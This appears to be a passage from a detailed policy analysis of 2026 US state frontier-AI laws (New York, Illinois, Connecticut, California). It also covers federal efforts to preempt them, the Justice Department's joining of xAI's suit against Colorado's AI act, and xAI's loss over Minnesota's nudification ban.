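Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals and replaces the version she signed in December, none of which had taken effect. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 72 hours start when a developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if it has not confirmed one.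 If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and pay a share of the new office's costs.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows most of these definitions and also requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins (2026) found no such requirement in California's law or New York's. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

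The Illinois act also lets developers comply by following a future federal standard instead, but only if that standard is substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. New York's act has a similar but looser clause that covers only incident reports.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill at a ceremony on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). According to the Daily Herald, Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed something similar but that many of them were "captive to special interests". OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one. Engine reports that the company saw it as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard for the whole market. Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), likewise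 concluded that the three states had created "essentially a national framework". This is a fair description for the largest developers, since they release the same models everywhere.

Connecticut's act is much longer but requires far less of frontier developers. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Governor Ned Lamont signed it on 27 May, while Holland & Knight (2026) give 29 May. Its 39 sections cover chatbots, hiring tools, social media and more. The frontier provisions protect employees who assess catastrophic risks and have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial danger to the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Large developers must have an internal channel for such reports by 1 January 2027, according to LexBlog. Connecticut did not require safety frameworks, incident reports or audits. Its rules on hiring tools mainly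 require disclosure, and Holland & Knight noted that the act does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination".

California already had SB 53, and its legislature added rules for those who check AI systems. SB 813 lets the state designate independent organisations to assess AI under a voluntary scheme, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from doing audits needed to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard.

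On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the order to alarm over rogue AI incidents and noted that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. He also signed bills that require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and bar employers from relying solely on automated systems to dismiss or discipline workers, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

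### Whether the order held legislators back

In June, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the order did not seem to have discouraged states. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent", and the bill passed almost unanimously with Republican votes. The story also cited the rise in the number of bills, but that is weak evidence because introducing a bill takes little effort.

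The drop in the number of states passing AI laws gives more reason to suspect some deterrence. By 1 July, 29 states had passed one, down from 39 a year earlier, and Brennen thought federal pressure might have contributed. The calendar explains part of the drop. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for four of the ten states. Ten other states without a new law, including California, were still in session. The states that did pass AI laws passed an average of 3.8 each, up from 3.1.

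Brennen found no simple pattern, by party or by broadband (BEAD) funding, in which states passed AI laws. If the order had worked as intended, Republican states and states with the most funding at stake should have held back more than the rest. About 61% of states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States with new laws had an average BEAD allocation of $742.2 million, and states without them had $920.9 million.

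That second gap is in the direction the White House would have wanted, but California and Texas account for most or all of it. Moving California into the group with laws changes the averages to $779.6 million and $873.7 million. (Brennen's article assigns these two figures to the wrong groups, as the national total shows.) Texas, which has the largest allocation of any state, could account for the rest. Total allocations are also only a rough guide to what a state stood to lose, because the order threatened only non-deployment funds.

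Virginia is the clearest reported case of lawmakers holding back on AI bills. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) says the threat to broadband money influenced them. The regular session ended in mid-March, around the deadline for the Commerce list, so legislators had to act without knowing which laws the list would name. The report fits Bullock's view that the funding threat could influence legislation more than any other part of the order.

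Virginia's legislators had another reason for caution, because Governor Glenn Youngkin had vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in 2025, but that reason was weaker after he left office in January 2026. They did pass HB 797, which requires a state commission to study whether independent organisations could verify AI systems. WilmerHale counts Virginia among the states with an AI auditing framework, which overstates a bill that only requires a feasibility study.

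MultiState also reports direct political pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah. Utah was one of the six states where Botero and Zweifel-Keegan had found frontier AI bills. By July only Illinois had passed one; Republican-led Nebraska and Tennessee had not. Pressure from a president of their own party may have mattered more to Republican legislators in these states than the prospect of a lawsuit, although most bills on a new subject fail in their first year.

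The order may have had more influence on what states regulated. It barred Trump's advisers from proposing to preempt state laws on child safety or data centres, and the White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers. Brennen suggests this made the two subjects feel safer, but adds that both would probably have attracted attention without the order. His centre had already predicted the rise of chatbot bills.

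The retreat from broad AI laws began before Trump signed the order in December 2025. The Associated Press attributes it to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed bills they considered too hard on the industry. Newsom issued his veto in 2024, Virginia's governor did so in early 2025, and Colorado postponed its act in August 2025.

Industry lobbying is a more likely explanation than Trump's order for the RAISE Act rewrite, which DLA Piper had found suggestive. Andrews, reporting for the IAPP, traced the changes to pressure from technology companies, and the sponsors complained of "millions in lobbying" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Hochul showed little sign of deferring to Washington. When she signed the act, she wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". She had also copied SB 53,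 an odd choice for a governor trying to appease Trump, since the White House had attacked that law in its leaked draft.

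## January to December 2026: federal action, the Colorado lawsuit and the first rulings

State legislators did most of their work in 2026 without an official list of the laws the administration objected to. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, wrote in a 22 June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the Justice Department was the only agency to have met its deadline.

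### What the agencies did

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January, a day before the deadline. Her memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), repeated the order's legal grounds word for word. It gave seats to the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the offices of two other senior officials, and let Bondi add more. It did not mention the Civil Rights Division, which later mattered in the department's first case. The task force is separate from the one on AI misuse that Government Executive's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) reported in November.

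The Commerce list of condemned state laws missed its deadline of 11 March and had still not been published when the WLF commentary came out in June. It had probably not appeared by the end of November either. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, and it would probably have mentioned the list if it had been published.

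Without the list, the FCC's 90-day period for opening its proceeding never started. Baker Botts had expected Commerce to name laws first and the Justice Department to sue over them afterward. The order did not require that sequence, and the Justice Department went to court without waiting for the list.

The leftover broadband money was delayed for every state, whatever its AI laws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that runs BEAD, was expected in March to publish both general guidance on spending the money and the notice tying it to AI laws. Days before the deadline, the agency said it needed more time to review comments, and neither document came out, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that he expected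 a plan within two months. In June, the NTIA's head promised guidance "this summer".

In early September, the agency decided to spend some of the remaining $21 billion on homes and businesses that still lacked service. The next day, it said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). Later that month six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, urged it to release the guidance.

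The NTIA's stated reason for the delay was unrelated to AI, so the delay does not show that it was punishing anyone. But the delay does weaken the threat to withhold the money. A state that repealed its AI law in 2026 would still not have received access to the money, because no state had it, and each new use the NTIA finds for the money leaves less to withhold.

The FTC said in April that its policy statement would come "very soon". On 1 July, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft, which Broadband Breakfast still called a proposal in late November. According to the draft, federal rules override state laws such as Colorado's AI act by implication, but only where the two conflict. This is close to the ordinary rule on conflicts between state and federal law. A conflict would exist only if a company could not obey the state law without deceiving its customers. That is hard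 to show, and Bullock had found nothing in Colorado's act that required a false output.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC in July that it "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The FTC cannot do so through a policy statement, at least. The draft's main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

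### xAI's suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court on 9 April, less than twelve weeks before the state's AI act was due to take effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses.

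On free speech, xAI argued that Colorado would be dictating what Grok expresses. It said that avoiding algorithmic discrimination would require it to change how the model decides what to include in an answer, add guardrails or reweight its training data. It also objected to the act's disclosure duties as compelled speech. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a client alert from Jenner & Block, add that xAI said the act burdened its users' speech.

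xAI made the interstate commerce arguments that the firms had expected from the task force. It said the act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was, and that the burden of retraining a model nationwide was "clearly excessive" relative to speculative local benefits. It also argued that the act violated due process because terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk artificial intelligence system" were too vague for a developer to know its duties, which left the attorney general almost free to decide whom to pursue. Its equal protection argument concerned an exemption for efforts to increase diversity, and the Justice Department took up that argument two weeks later.

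A court might also have had to decide how far, if at all, the act applied to xAI, because the act covered only high-risk systems and Grok is a general-purpose model.

### The department's equal protection argument

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Colorado did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico allowed it the same day. Proskauer (2026) thought the move was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump signed the order.

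The department relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which entitles the federal government to join an equal protection case if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. This probably helps explain why the department chose an equal protection theory. WilmerHale had warned that the government might lack standing to bring its own commerce claim. Joining a company's equal protection claim got the department into court without starting its own suit.

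Its complaint had two counts. The first, on compelled discrimination, concerned the act's coverage of unlawful differential "impact" as well as treatment. According to the department, this meant that statistics alone could make a company liable. A business using a hiring system would have to monitor the results, assess the risk of discrimination and correct the system, even if no court had found that it had broken the law. The department argued that some disparities between groups will always turn up, and that a business that fears liability will try to remove them by taking race, sex or religion into account. Where places are limited, as in hiring or university admissions, helping one group means intentionally disadvantaging another. A state that pushes companies into this, the department argued, violates the Equal Protection Clause.

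The second count, on authorised discrimination, challenged the exemption. Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department said this allowed intentional differential treatment without the justification the Constitution requires.

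Colorado has not answered either count in court. Its response to xAI's complaint was due on 12 June, but the court suspended the deadlines before then. Weiser's office declined to comment when the department joined the case, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The weakest part of the first count is the step from correcting a disparity to discriminating on purpose. The act required reasonable care, a lower standard than equal results, and it covered only impacts that were already "unlawful". A company can also often reduce a disparity without treating anyone differently by race or sex. For example, if a hiring model marks down applicants for employment gaps that do not predict performance, the company can drop that factor for everyone.

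The second count is harder to answer because it concerns an exemption written into the act. But the exemption was narrower than the Justice Department (2026) suggested in its press release, which described a carve-out for "discriminatory algorithms designed to advance 'diversity'". The exemption covered widening a pool of applicants, which is different from choosing among them. If a court struck out only the exemption, companies would face a stricter law.

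The order had named only commerce and preemption as specific grounds for lawsuits, so the department had to rely on the order's catch-all. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce and that the press release did not mention the task force. The order had attacked Colorado's act for forcing models to produce false results, and a department official repeated that charge in the press release. The equal protection claim does not depend on that charge, because a state could not defend compelled racial discrimination by showing that the outputs were accurate.

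Barnes & Thornburg thought a win on this theory could limit rules on biased AI well beyond Colorado, including rules made by federal agencies. Such a win would have little effect on frontier AI laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose duties do not depend on anyone's race or sex.

### The pause in enforcement

On the day the department joined, xAI and Weiser asked the court to suspend the case and pause enforcement. The department then filed its own joint motion asking for the same. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the department's motion on 27 April because a pause would save the parties money and the court time.

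Under his order, Weiser may not open an investigation or otherwise start enforcement, even after a ruling on a preliminary injunction, over violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling. The order also covers any replacement for the act that the legislature passed in the same session. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting final rules under the act or its replacement.

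The WLF commentary calls this the task force's first win and says the court "fully blocked enforcement". The practical effect was close to that, since only the attorney general could enforce the act. But Colorado agreed to the pause, and the judge did not rule on whether the act was constitutional. Cooper and colleagues described the pause as protecting only xAI, but the order contains no such limit, so other companies appear to benefit too.

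The firms' advice changed less than the situation did. In December they had told clients to keep complying with state laws. Proskauer now told employers to prepare as though the act would take effect on 30 June, but to watch the lawsuit in case it made that work unnecessary. Cooper and colleagues went a little further, telling companies to follow the case to see whether they would have to comply at all. On 1 May, Barnes & Thornburg told clients to monitor the case and the legislature while evaluating their position. Its alert said the act would take effect on 30 June unless a court intervened, but did not mention that a judge had suspended enforcement four days earlier.

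In December, several firms had said that a suit based on interstate commerce or preemption would probably fail. None of these three alerts estimated the odds of the equal protection claim. They focused on what might follow, including more suits by companies that now knew the government might support them.

### Why Colorado replaced its act

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, 20 days after the department joined the case. The new law relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

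Colorado had been trying to change the act well before the lawsuit, although the timing makes the suit look decisive. Polis had reservations from the start, Weiser also had doubts, and the legislature had already postponed the act once. Cooper and colleagues quote the two men's warning that a "state-by-state patchwork" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector, which is also one of the order's main complaints. The act was due to take effect on 30 June, so even without the lawsuit, legislators would have had to amend it, postpone it again or let it start.

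Proskauer read the suit partly as a sign of growing concern that the legislature would not amend the act in time. The court's order of 27 April already provided for a replacement for the act, so the parties evidently thought one was possible. The order also reduced the pressure on legislators, because Weiser could no longer enforce the act on 30 June.

The lawsuit may still have affected the result. It made another simple postponement less attractive, since the original text would have remained open to legal challenge, and it strengthened the position of those who wanted to drop the duties on discrimination altogether. Most likely, Colorado would have weakened the act anyway, and the suit influenced how quickly and how far it did so.

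The case remains open. By mid-November, xAI had not requested its injunction, Colorado had not filed an answer, and the only new docket entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI can amend its complaint to challenge the replacement law. The Justice Department's complaint still addresses the repealed act, and much of it would make little sense against a law based on notices.

### Minnesota and California

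xAI did get a ruling in Minnesota, where it lost. The state's HF 1606 bans AI "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to someone's image. A company that controls a website, app or program must prevent its users from doing this, and faces penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. According to xAI's complaint, the company is liable even if it did not know about the image or intend it. xAI says its own policies already forbid users to make such images of real people without consent. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much.

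The Justice Department gave xAI less support in Minnesota than it had in Colorado. On 18 August it filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party to the case. Constantin (2026), in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*, reports that the department argued the state's ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no side on the injunction.

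Even this limited support was an odd choice. According to Fortune (2026), the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. A ban on fake nude images is easy to describe as such a law.

xAI's delay in suing weakened its case. It sued on 27 July, almost three months after the law was signed, and asked for an emergency order two days later. The law was to take effect on 1 August. Judge Donovan Frank refused the emergency order on 31 July because the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he also refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September, mainly because of the delay and because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities, meaning the harm to each side,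 weighed heavily in the state's favour.

Frank did not discuss whether the law violated the First Amendment, so his decision is a poor guide to how such laws will ultimately fare. But it shows that a company can lose the early stage of a case without a court considering its constitutional argument. xAI appealed the same day.

California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, more closely resembles the frontier AI laws. xAI sued to block it in December 2025. A district court refused a preliminary injunction, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in late April, according to Cooper and colleagues. A Ninth Circuit decision on compelled disclosure could also affect SB 53. The Justice Department's filings in Colorado and Minnesota did not concern SB 53 or any other frontier AI law.

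### Back to Congress

On 20 March, the White House published the legislative proposal that section 8 of the order called for. Trump had set no deadline for it, but it came out before the FTC's draft, when the Commerce list was already late. The proposal asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

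Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the moratorium in 2025, released a draft bill the same month that would override conflicting state laws. MultiState describes it as wide-ranging, also covering child safety, platform liability and intellectual property. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would give a permanent legal basis to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would help agencies develop voluntary best practices. The WLF commentary suggests that federal agencies could then occupy the whole field and displace state laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because courts infer preemption from extensive federal regulation, and voluntary practices leave much unregulated.

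The most developed proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws targeting AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people deploy and use AI. An AI commission of House members still said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic, which the draft would have regulated, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favour.

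Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is more specific about what states may not do. It would bar them from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The bill would not affect generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors or states' own purchasing.

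Democrats won the House in November and take control in January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. Deciding which laws are more protective could be difficult. Illinois requires annual audits and New York does not. If a federal law required audits but allowed more time to report an incident, New York's law would be weaker on audits but stricter on reporting.

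A federal floor would also not achieve the main aim of Trump's order, because developers that release one model nationwide would still have to comply with the strictest state's law. It would mostly add duties in states that have none. Trump would have to sign such a bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.
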